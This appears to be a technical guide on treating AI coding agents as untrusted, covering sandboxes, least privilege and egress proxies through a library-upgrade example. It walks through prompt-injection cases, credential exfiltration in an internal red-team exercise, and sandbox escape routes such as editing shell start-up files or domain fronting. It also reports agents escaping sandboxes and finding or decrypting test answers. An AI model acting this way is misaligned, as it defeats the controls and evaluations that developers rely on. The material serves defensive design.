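# Designing developer environments that treat the AI coding agent as untrusted

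## Why a coding agent is treated as untrusted

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A developer typically starts the agent on a laptop, inside a software project's folder, and describes the task in ordinary language. The agent then works with the developer's own files, network connection and logins. It would be of little use without them, but they also let a harmful command from the agent do as much damage as the same command typed by the developer.

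Some engineers build the agent's working environment on the assumption that the agent is untrusted. This means that, whatever the agent's intentions, they give it only access whose misuse the design can tolerate. Safety then does not depend on the agent behaving well, though it may do so perfectly for years.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a separate program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model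 replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message and no further call.

The agent's closing message appears after the commands have run and the files have changed, so a user who reads only that message is too late to stop any of the work.

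Everything the harness collects also ends up in one prompt. The developer's request, a README file from someone else's project and the error output of a failed test are all in the same sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Codex gives these items roles with different weights, which influence the model's output but don't determine it. Security guidance written in an agent's instruction files has the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues point out that it works only through the model, so later text can override it.

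Software outside the model has to enforce any real limit on the agent, and that software may not cover every tool the agent uses. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from other servers must provide their own protection.

### Whose authority the agent uses

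The example from here on is a routine upgrade of a library that a team's web service depends on. A developer asks the agent to upgrade the library and open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main codebase. The developer's account can reach the repository (the project's files and their history) and a private package registry, the company's internal server for libraries. It also has the password to a staging database, which the team uses to rehearse releases, and a production deployment key, which is used to release new code to customers. The upgrade doesn't require the deployment key, but the agent can read it because it is stored in a configuration file open to any program the developer starts.

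Ambient authority is the set of permissions a program has merely because of where it runs or who started it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and gives the Unix file system as an example. A program that opens a file there presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. In the upgrade, nobody decides to give the agent the deployment key. The agent has access to it because the harness runs shell commands under the developer's account.

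Permission prompts limit the agent's access less than one might expect. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this boundary is only a prompt, and that a shell command, once the user approves it, "can still write anywhere your user account can". In auto mode, where a classifier handles most approvals, the file tools can read files outside the folder without asking.

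*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested what an agent does with permissions it happens to have. Goel built a simple agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without protective measures. The agent reached secrets in its environment variables in all ten runs of one scenario, and pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs of another. It followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten, and in four out of ten it used the shell for a job that needed only the file tools. The runs were few, the model is no longer current, and Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary work. They are more useful for showing how the failures happen. The agent used tools that worked as intended, with permissions it had, and none of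 the failures required a software vulnerability.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

This kind of problem long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how the time-sharing company Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

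The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy found no single line of code to blame. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant updating the compiler whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written its debugging output using only the capability the user had given it.

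A coding agent is in the same position as a compiler, except that the people who can direct it include strangers. To upgrade a library, it reads release notes, a migration guide and perhaps some discussion of known bugs, mostly written by people the developer has never met. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several US universities, among others, describes a case in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys on a developer's machine and send them out with a network command that the product mistakenly allowed without approval.

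In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explicitly linked prompt injection to Hardy's confused deputy problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts each token from all the text so far. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The NCSC therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and reconsidering the use of a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining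 risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

### Three sources of harm, one boundary

Outside attackers are only one source of risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers.

User misuse includes deliberate harm. It also includes a developer telling the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command the developer does not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. In the upgrade example, the agent might find the deployment key and deploy the new version to production to see whether it works. Outside attackers can use prompt injection, or they can attack the harness and the software around it by conventional means. A new package version gives them two openings, because it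 contains code that will run and text that the agent will read. Pinning the version and verifying signatures help protect against malicious code, but they do not prevent prompt injection through the package's documentation.

A coding agent can cause harm because a developer is careless, the model is overeager or an attacker has planted hostile text. Addressing each cause takes a different defence, such as training for employees, better alignment for models or filters for hostile text. A boundary around the agent can limit the harm from all three. If the deployment key is not in the agent's environment, a careless developer cannot have the agent use it, an overeager agent cannot find it and an attacker cannot extract it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". It makes no assumptions about how the model behaves and relies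 on a reference monitor outside the model to check each action against a policy before the action happens. The security argument should therefore still hold when a team changes models, which it may do every few months.

Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Training and filters lower the likelihood, while a boundary on the agent's access caps the damage. A tight boundary also lets the agent work without asking for permission at every step. This matters because people who see too many permission requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

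*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agent products. By its count, sensitive information flowed where it should not have in all eleven, and at least six involved more privilege than the task required. The paper chose the attacks itself and judged after the fact that established security principles could have prevented them, so it explains the attacks but doesn't test whether those principles would have stopped them.

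A boundary does not prevent every harm. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even after the customer has blocked all unauthorized access, the program can still do its job badly or leak the data it was given. Bad work can be detected from the wrong output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the prevention of such leaks confinement, and described being confined as "not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint on it while it runs. Similarly, calling a coding agent untrusted describes its surroundings, not its character.

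Lampson also showed that complete confinement is hard, because a program can leak data by encoding it in the bill for its services or in the load it puts on the machine. He had no general technical remedy for a program that does its job badly. Even a perfectly confined agent can write a faulty upgrade, so someone has to check the code.

### The exercise of February 2026

Anthropic's account includes a test of what happens without such a boundary. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher used an email to trick an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher supplied. The prompt looked like routine work, but it led Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The same prompt led to the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

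Model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, because they work largely by comparing the agent's actions with what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. An ICML 2026 paper, *Position: Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, illustrates the general problem with a command to delete user data. The same command may be a routine reset of a test system or an attack on a production system, depending on who is asking and what that person has the authority to request, and neither fact is in the text.

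In Anthropic's judgement, only the environment could have stopped the attack, through a network control that refuses the upload whatever the reason for it and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. The figure of 24 in 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked on the Claude of early 2026, not how often employees fall for such emails. A later model might refuse to send credentials anywhere, but developers move credentials between systems for good reasons, and a model that refused every time would get in the way of legitimate work.

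### Whether better models make the boundary unnecessary

One objection is that this approach treats a temporary weakness as permanent. Models have become much harder to trick, while restricted environments take engineering time, slow the agent down and sometimes stop it from finishing a task. If models keep getting harder to trick, a developer might reasonably give an agent the same freedom as an experienced colleague.

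On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, so roughly one in six gets through. Both failure rates will probably fall, but neither is low enough to trust the agent with a production key, because an attacker can keep trying.

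Anthropic's main reply is that capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often past restrictions "nobody thought to write down". The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic does not say how often this happens, so these cases remain anecdotes. But none of them involved an attacker, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them.

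Better models also receive more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it says it would have rejected a year earlier. Failures become less likely but more damaging, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep improving models, which are the main protection against whatever harm the boundary allows, but it does not show that anyone can do without the boundary. Another worry is that capable agents will break through the boundary too. That became harder to dismiss after OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, but it is a reason to build a better boundary.

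Companies don't give even experienced colleagues unlimited access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every user and every program should have only the privileges needed for the job.

### What the upgrade needs

That rule is least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the permissions necessary for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly by ordinary mishaps, because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Two more of their eight design principles help put it into practice. Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access and somebody grants it what it needs. A mistake then usually prevents the program from doing something it should, which people notice quickly. If the program instead starts with full access and somebody removes the dangerous parts, a mistake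 leaves something open, perhaps for years. The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object.

For the upgrade, one starts from an empty list and adds what the agent cannot do without.

| Within reach | What the task needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A working copy to edit; permission to push one new branch and open one pull request | Writing to the main branch, changing settings, reading other repositories |
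| Private package registry | Downloading the new version and the packages it depends on | Publishing, replacing or deleting packages |
| Staging database | Usually nothing, if the tests can run on a temporary database with invented records | The staging data and the developer's password |
| Production deployment key | Nothing | The key, in any form |

Teams are most likely to disagree about the staging database entry, because some have tests that run only against staging. In that case, the agent needs its own login, restricted to test data. The pull request also needs more thought than its place in the table suggests, because on many projects a proposed change automatically starts a build. Goel warns that these builds often run with production credentials and deployment rights that the agent lacks. An agent without the deployment key could therefore reach production by adding a script to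 its own changes.

None of these limits exist on the developer's laptop. The agent's commands run under the developer's account, so the operating system treats them the same as the developer's own. The first step in separating the two is to run the agent somewhere else.

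## Choosing a disposable sandbox for the agent

A sandbox can run on the developer's own laptop. It separates the agent's commands from the host, the machine outside the sandbox with the developer's own files and programs. Sandboxes differ in which software enforces that separation, how much an attacker would have to break to get past it, and how long they last. An ephemeral sandbox exists for one task or session and is then destroyed, along with anything harmful left inside.

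### What an attacker would have to break

Programs reach files, the network and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies. The boundary can consist of rules in the host's kernel, lie inside a language runtime such as WebAssembly, or surround a separate kernel for the sandbox.

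Rules in the host's kernel are the lightest option. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a program's file and network access against a policy. Linux has several mechanisms, which tools combine. Bubblewrap starts a program with a private view of the system, in which only the chosen folders exist. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files and network ports, for itself and everything it starts. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can, for example, block calls that load kernel code in a program that doesn't need to make them.

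*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp. Before a command starts, Landlock limits it to named folders and ports, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls. When a decision depends on details that exist only once the command is running, such as the address it tries to contact, the filter passes the call to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks its own copy of the request and makes the connection itself, so the command can't swap in a different address after the check. All ten of the paper's tests came out as intended. For example, reading a file outside the permitted folders failed, and reading one inside them worked. The tests confirm that the rules take effect, but none of them involved an attempt to get around the rules.

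An agent can get past such rules only through a bug in the host's kernel or a gap in the rules. Wang and Zheng leave kernel bugs out of their threat model. Gaps are easy to create by accident because whoever writes the rules has to think of every path that matters. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can wrap all of Claude Code in Seatbelt or bubblewrap, stops the agent from writing to a project's Git hooks, the scripts that run automatically when someone commits or pushes code. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later.

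A container bundles a program with its own files and gives it a private view of processes and the network, but it still runs on the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server and found that the container product reported the same kernel version as the server. If ordinary programs can exploit a kernel bug, code in the container therefore can too. On a Mac, containers run inside a Linux virtual machine, so code that escapes a container reaches that virtual machine first. Careless settings can make an escape much easier. An agent that builds container images needs a Docker Engine, the background service that builds them, and some developers connect the agent to the host's engine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, this gives the agent full access to the developer's environment.

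gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes a much narrower range of calls to the host. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests its filter allowed 84 kinds of call, out of the several hundred that Linux offers. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel within reach of those 84 calls.

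A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. An attacker who gains full control of that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, they must break either the virtual machine monitor (the host program that supplies the machine's virtual disk and network card) or the hardware support that keeps its memory separate. Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, also runs under a strict filter, which allowed 55 kinds of call to the host in the same tests.

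Products that use the same type of sandbox can differ in how safe they are. Microsandbox also uses microVMs, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no system-call filter on its monitor. The self-hosted version of E2B still used a Firecracker release it had adopted 399 days earlier. Developers of engines like Firecracker usually have a fix ready on the day they disclose a bug, but the fix doesn't protect a product's users until the product adopts it.

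Running the agent on a remote machine keeps it off the developer's laptop, so it can't reach local files unless somebody uploads them. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted platforms give each agent its own microVM because agents from many customers share one server, and containers would isolate them too weakly. An agent that escaped its microVM would threaten the provider and its other customers before it threatened the developer. The drawbacks are that the provider holds a copy of the code and the agent still needs access to the team's repository and package registry.

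How likely an escape is depends on who is trying. An agent that has followed a planted instruction will usually find it easier to misuse the files and logins it already has than to attack a kernel. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with excessive permissions still has them inside a container or a microVM. But escapes are no longer only theoretical. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 found and chained several vulnerabilities, and a boundary that depends on the host's entire kernel gives such an agent more places to look for them.

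### What each boundary costs

The most useful recent timings come from two papers that each present their own sandboxing system. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a laptop chip with their tool and with Docker, then ran the Redis database under both. *Nanvix* (2026) measured how long a small web server on a 20-core machine took to start and answer its first request, and how long each later request took.

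| Boundary | Time to start | Cost while running | Date and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ms | 0.12 ms per request | April 2026, Intel Xeon server, 20 cores, 32 GB |
| Landlock and seccomp | 6 ms | No measurable loss of Redis throughput | May 2026, AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 6 cores, 8 GB |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | Redis at 76% of normal throughput | May 2026, the same Ryzen machine |
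| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms per request | April 2026, the same Xeon server |
| Firecracker microVM | 1,055 ms from scratch, 69 ms from a snapshot | 0.24 ms per request | April 2026, the same Xeon server |

The start-up column mixes two kinds of measurement, so only large differences in it are meaningful. Even for a single product, the start-up time depends on which steps are included. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports 94 ms for Firecracker from scratch and 30 ms with the virtual network adapter already in place. The *Nanvix* figure is eleven times higher than the 94 ms figure, partly because it includes a full Linux boot, network set-up and starting the web server.

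How often the developer has to wait for a sandbox to start matters more. Wang and Zheng consider an agent that starts a new sandbox for every command, dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, a container that takes 260 ms to start would add nearly eight seconds of waiting per minute. But an agent can also keep one sandbox for the whole task. The library upgrade might take half an hour, so a one-second delay at the start is a poor reason to accept a weaker boundary.

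Memory is harder to compare. A microVM needs memory for its own kernel, and *TideSand* (2026) found that coding agents' sandboxes use the processor in short bursts but hold on to their memory in between. In a test on the Xeon server that started a new sandbox for every request, freshly booted Firecracker machines used up to 2,211 MiB in total at 43 requests a second. Machines restored from a snapshot handled the same load with 382 MiB. Plain processes peaked at 553 MiB while serving a hundred times as many requests. The test program only sent back a 32-byte message, so the figures reflect the overhead of virtualization and are a poor guide to the needs of a real project, whose compilers and tests may need several gigabytes in any kind of sandbox. A developer running one agent will barely notice the difference, but it will raise costs for a company running hundreds.

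Disk speed can determine which sandbox suits a large codebase. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40% and added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection. Neither affected response times much, because those agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that compiles a project and runs thousands of tests reads files constantly, so the same slowdown could be noticeable. Teams considering gVisor should time their test suite in it first.

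### From image to disposal

A disposable sandbox starts from an image, which is a fixed copy of the operating system, the programming tools and usually the agent's software. For the upgrade, the team would build an image with the right language version and a test database, but no passwords or keys. The team can record a cryptographic hash of each component so that an altered download fails the check, as Prasakis does for the kernel and base file system of his tool, SideKernel. The team also needs to rebuild the image every few weeks to pick up security fixes.

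A sandbox starts by booting the image or restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running machine, including its memory. The fast start in the table comes from restoring a snapshot, but this also restores whatever was in memory. If someone logged in to the package registry before taking the snapshot, every sandbox restored from it has that login.

The tool then makes the workspace (the project files the agent will work on) available. It can mount a folder from the host, so that the agent edits the originals, or give the agent a copy. After that, the agent installs the new library version, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits the code.

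When the agent finishes, the developer exports the result. For the upgrade, this should include only the source changes and a test log. Exporting the whole disk, or saving it as the image for next time, would also keep every change the new library's install script made. Finally, the tool deletes the sandbox.

Deleting the sandbox removes changes an attacker has made, such as an altered compiler, a background process or a line in a start-up file. It also removes secrets left in caches and command histories. Each task starts from the clean image, so a malicious package has to compromise the sandbox again every time.

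Deleting the sandbox can't bring back data the agent has already sent out, restore rows deleted from the staging database, or withdraw a package published to the registry. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. The exported changes survive by design, so a back door in the source code leaves the sandbox with the upgrade. Deletion also destroys evidence, so a team that wants to investigate an incident has to copy the logs out first, preferably while the agent is still running.

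Developers tend to dislike reinstalling tools and repeating settings, and most products let something persist. In Docker's sandboxes, the file system survives a restart and disappears only when the user removes the sandbox. A developer who stops the sandbox each evening without removing it has one long-lived machine, which may still contain malicious code that a package installed months earlier. SideKernel starts a fresh microVM every time, but a save command adds the current packages and settings to a personal image that later sandboxes start from. This is convenient and reasonably safe if the developer saves before running the agent on unfamiliar code, but saving afterwards would carry any infection into every later sandbox that starts from the image.

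Text kept between sessions can be as dangerous as software. Anthropic lists the places where an agent's context survives: product memory, the instruction files Claude reads at the start of a session, mounted workspaces, and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state. A prompt injection that reaches any of them takes effect again whenever the agent starts. The safest things to keep are therefore those the agent can't write to, such as the team's image and a read-only cache of packages. If the agent learns something useful during the upgrade, it can propose a change to the instruction file in its pull request, where a colleague will read it.

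### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different sandbox in each of three products: a gVisor container, operating-system rules and a virtual machine. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in the gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so the company mainly has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from one another. Its engineers focused most of their review on the software they had written themselves, because well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years. The drawback of this design is that the agent can't access the user's files, and its file system lasts for only one session.

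Claude Code runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and by default it allows reading, restricts writing to the workspace and blocks the network. In the upgrade example, a sandboxed command could therefore still read the deployment key in the developer's configuration file, but it couldn't send the key anywhere. The harness remains outside the sandbox and determines for each command whether to apply it. This allows it to run legitimate commands that fail under the restrictions, but a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user clicking "approve", can also lead it to run a command with no sandbox.

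A harness on the host can also run hostile code before the agent does anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, a repository's settings file contained a command that Claude Code ran at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying such processing until the user has agreed.

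The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. It runs code in a local virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The machine can access the folder the user has selected and Claude's configuration folder, and the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control inside the machine. Originally, the agent loop also ran in the virtual machine. No process outside the machine had the authority to make an exception, so no one could get one through a prompt or a click.

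Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine because whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. With the loop on the host, Claude can still reply while the machine is down, and the code it runs stays inside the machine. Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine enforces the same file and network limits on that code. This seems right for the code, but the host now runs a program that regularly handles text from strangers, so bugs in that program matter more. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them need to reach programs on the host, and now treats them like any other software the user installs.

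Other builders have used both arrangements. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released prototypes that leave Claude Code or Codex on the host and send every command to a separate Linux sandbox. The hosted platforms in *Tide* run the harness inside the microVM with the workspace, and only the model runs elsewhere. For coding, there is a good case for putting the harness inside, because its file tools and plug-ins are then within the same boundary as its commands. A crash is also less of a problem for a developer, who can read an error message, than for an office worker.

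Cowork can mount a folder from the host in three ways. A read-only mount lets the agent read the files, but it has to write its output elsewhere. A read-write mount gives it full control of the folder, so it can delete everything inside. The third option lets the agent create and edit files but not delete them, which guards against an overly broad cleanup command, though the agent can still overwrite everything in a file.

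Links can also expose files outside a mounted folder. A symbolic link points to another location, which may be outside the permitted folder, so the software must follow the link before checking the resulting path. Hard links are more difficult to handle because they are additional names for the same file, so there is nothing to follow. Docker acknowledges that when its sandboxes mount a folder directly, an agent can use a hard link in that folder to read and change a file elsewhere on the host.

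Corporate customers quickly noticed that their security software couldn't monitor the commands Claude ran inside Cowork's virtual machine. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on each laptop for signs of an attack, but the virtual machine appears on the host as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts virtual machines for its agents should plan for this gap from the start, for example by having each sandbox send its logs to the security team continuously.

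### Tools and defaults in late 2026

In *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (November 2026), Amiet compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for Kudelski Security. These four tools are a fair sample of what a developer can install today. Nono applies Seatbelt or Landlock rules to the agent for as long as the process runs. On Windows, it runs only through Microsoft's Linux subsystem. Nvidia's OpenShell also uses Landlock, along with seccomp and a Docker-based gateway on the same machine (NVIDIA, *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent*, 2026). Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs.

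Prasakis ran five microVM tools for the Mac through 23 tests of convenience, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. Docker Sandboxes passed 19, and Microsandbox passed 12. SideKernel also passed 19, but Prasakis created both the tool and the tests. The scores indicate how much trouble each tool will be to use, but not how hard it is to escape from.

Evidence on security is thinner. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, reports tests of six kinds of attack on four sandboxes, including nono and the one built into Claude Code, using a fake app with a file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked everything, though TNG considered each of them better than no sandbox. Two of the four were TNG's own products, which makes its admission that none blocked everything more credible but weakens any ranking of the sandboxes.

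Docker describes its sandboxes as having five layers of isolation. The first is the hypervisor, the software that runs each agent in a microVM with its own kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside, and Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary to contain it. The second is a private network for each sandbox, where all outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy on the host that checks it against a policy. The third is a separate Docker Engine inside the virtual machine, so the agent can build and run containers without using the host's engine. The fourth governs the workspace, which can be a folder mounted directly from the host, a private copy of a Git repository or no host folder at all. The fifth is a credential proxy that adds the model provider's key to outgoing requests, so the key never enters the sandbox.

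Some default settings weaken these layers. The usual run command mounts the current folder directly, which Docker says leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files. The agent could change a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default. This program holds the keys for logging in to other machines and Git servers, and it signs login requests without revealing the keys. Any process in the sandbox can use it to sign login requests, so a malicious package could log in to a server as the developer without stealing a key.

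The major coding agents now come with their own sandboxes. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as examples as of October 2026. Prasakis groups the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini with tools that rely on operating-system rules or language runtimes, so those three sandboxes don't give a local agent its own kernel.

An agent's sandbox may also be off until someone enables it. In Claude Code, a developer can turn it on with a command, or a company can turn it on for everyone through managed settings. Like the sandbox in Codex, it covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools, connected tool servers and hooks still run directly on the host, so Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It's worth testing any agent by asking it to read a harmless file outside the project, once through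 the shell and once through its file tool. If either attempt succeeds, the sandbox is off or doesn't cover that tool.

### The choice for the upgrade

For the library upgrade, the best choice is a local microVM that exists only for this task and has the harness inside it, mainly because the library's install script and tests are new code that nobody on the team has read, and they will run with whatever access the agent has. Operating-system rules would probably contain them, but those rules rely on the host's entire kernel and on a complete list of paths. A microVM starts with none of the developer's files and receives only what somebody puts in, which fits the principle of fail-safe defaults. It adds about a second and uses some memory.

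Docker Sandboxes would work with a few changes to its defaults. Its separate Docker Engine lets the tests start their temporary database in a container instead of using staging. The developer should turn off SSH agent forwarding and avoid adding local tool servers, which Docker runs on the host.

The workspace needs the most care. Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the repository and mounts the original read-only, so the agent can't change the developer's files. But the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files that Git ignores, where many projects keep passwords. The developer can avoid this by cloning the repository into an empty folder and starting the sandbox from there, because a fresh clone contains only what is in Git. If the deployment key was ever committed, it will still be in the project's history, and the team should replace it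 before any agent sees the repository.

Other circumstances would change the choice. On a Linux laptop without virtualization, running the whole agent inside nono or Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a reasonable substitute, provided the rules forbid reading the home folder. If the team wanted to upgrade fifty services overnight, remote microVMs would suit it better than a laptop. A company whose security staff insist on live monitoring may have to delay using microVMs until it has arranged to collect their logs.

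The deployment key is now outside the sandbox, along with the rest of the developer's files. But the agent still has to download the new library and read its migration guide, so the sandbox needs network access.

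## Controlling what the agent can reach over the network

The upgrade needs a network connection to download packages, and the same connection could carry the team's source code out. Builders usually control this connection with an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that the agent can't tamper with. The proxy checks each request against an allowlist of destinations the agent may contact, and it can refuse the request.

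### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent that follows a planted instruction can send out the developer's SSH keys if its network access isn't limited. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent without file limits can escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, it could add a command to the terminal's start-up file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access.

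Many tools limit either network access or file access much more strictly than the other. By default, Claude Code's sandbox relies on its network block alone to prevent the deployment key from leaking. The firewall in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, built for agents that run in automated builds, doesn't restrict file access, and GitHub says an agent behind it can still read SSH keys and cloud credentials. With either tool, one careless allowlist entry is enough for a leak. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox reduces the damage, but the agent still needs the source code, which many companies would not want leaked either.

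### One request from start to finish

When the package manager, the program that downloads and installs libraries, requests the new version from the private registry, the request has to go through the proxy. In *Flowsh* (2026), a shell designed for AI agents, the sandbox has no external network connection, only a socket (a channel between two programs) that leads to the proxy. Environment variables configure programs to use the socket, and a program that ignores them has no other way to connect externally. GitHub instead uses kernel rules that redirect web traffic to the proxy regardless of a program's settings and drop nearly all other traffic.

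The package manager requests a connection to the registry's hostname through the proxy. GitHub's proxy first rejects any name on a blocklist, then any name not on the allowlist, so a team can allow a whole company domain but still block one internal server within it. If the name passes, the proxy connects to the registry. The package manager and the registry then set up encryption with each other, so the proxy can't read the data it relays.

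If the proxy refuses the name, it returns an error. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that includes the reason in the error, so that tools fail immediately instead of hanging.

If the proxy crashes in GitHub's design, the kernel rules still block direct traffic, so the agent loses its connection and remains restricted. Claude Code's local sandbox has a riskier default. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox should change this setting.

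### What the proxy can read

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can read the hostname and port of each connection but not the requests inside it. It can allow connections to a package registry, but it can't distinguish downloading a package from publishing one. It also relies on the hostname that the sandboxed program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might exploit this through domain fronting, in which the connection names an allowed site while the encrypted request inside it names another site on the same hosting network.

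To decrypt traffic, the proxy needs its own certificate authority, which the sandbox must trust. Programs in the sandbox then accept the proxy's certificates as if they came from the destination. The proxy reads each request, applies its rules and re-encrypts the request for the destination. The rules in *Avalon-M1* can therefore match the path and the HTTP method (the type of request, such as GET for reading or POST for sending) as well as the host. Decryption also lets the proxy add credentials outside the sandbox to a request.

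Decrypting traffic has fairly small drawbacks for a coding sandbox. Programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working, requests take slightly longer, and a flaw in the proxy is more serious because it handles all the traffic unencrypted. GitHub leaves decryption off by default. When a team turns it on, the firewall creates a new certificate authority for each session, valid for at most a day and trusted only inside the agent's container.

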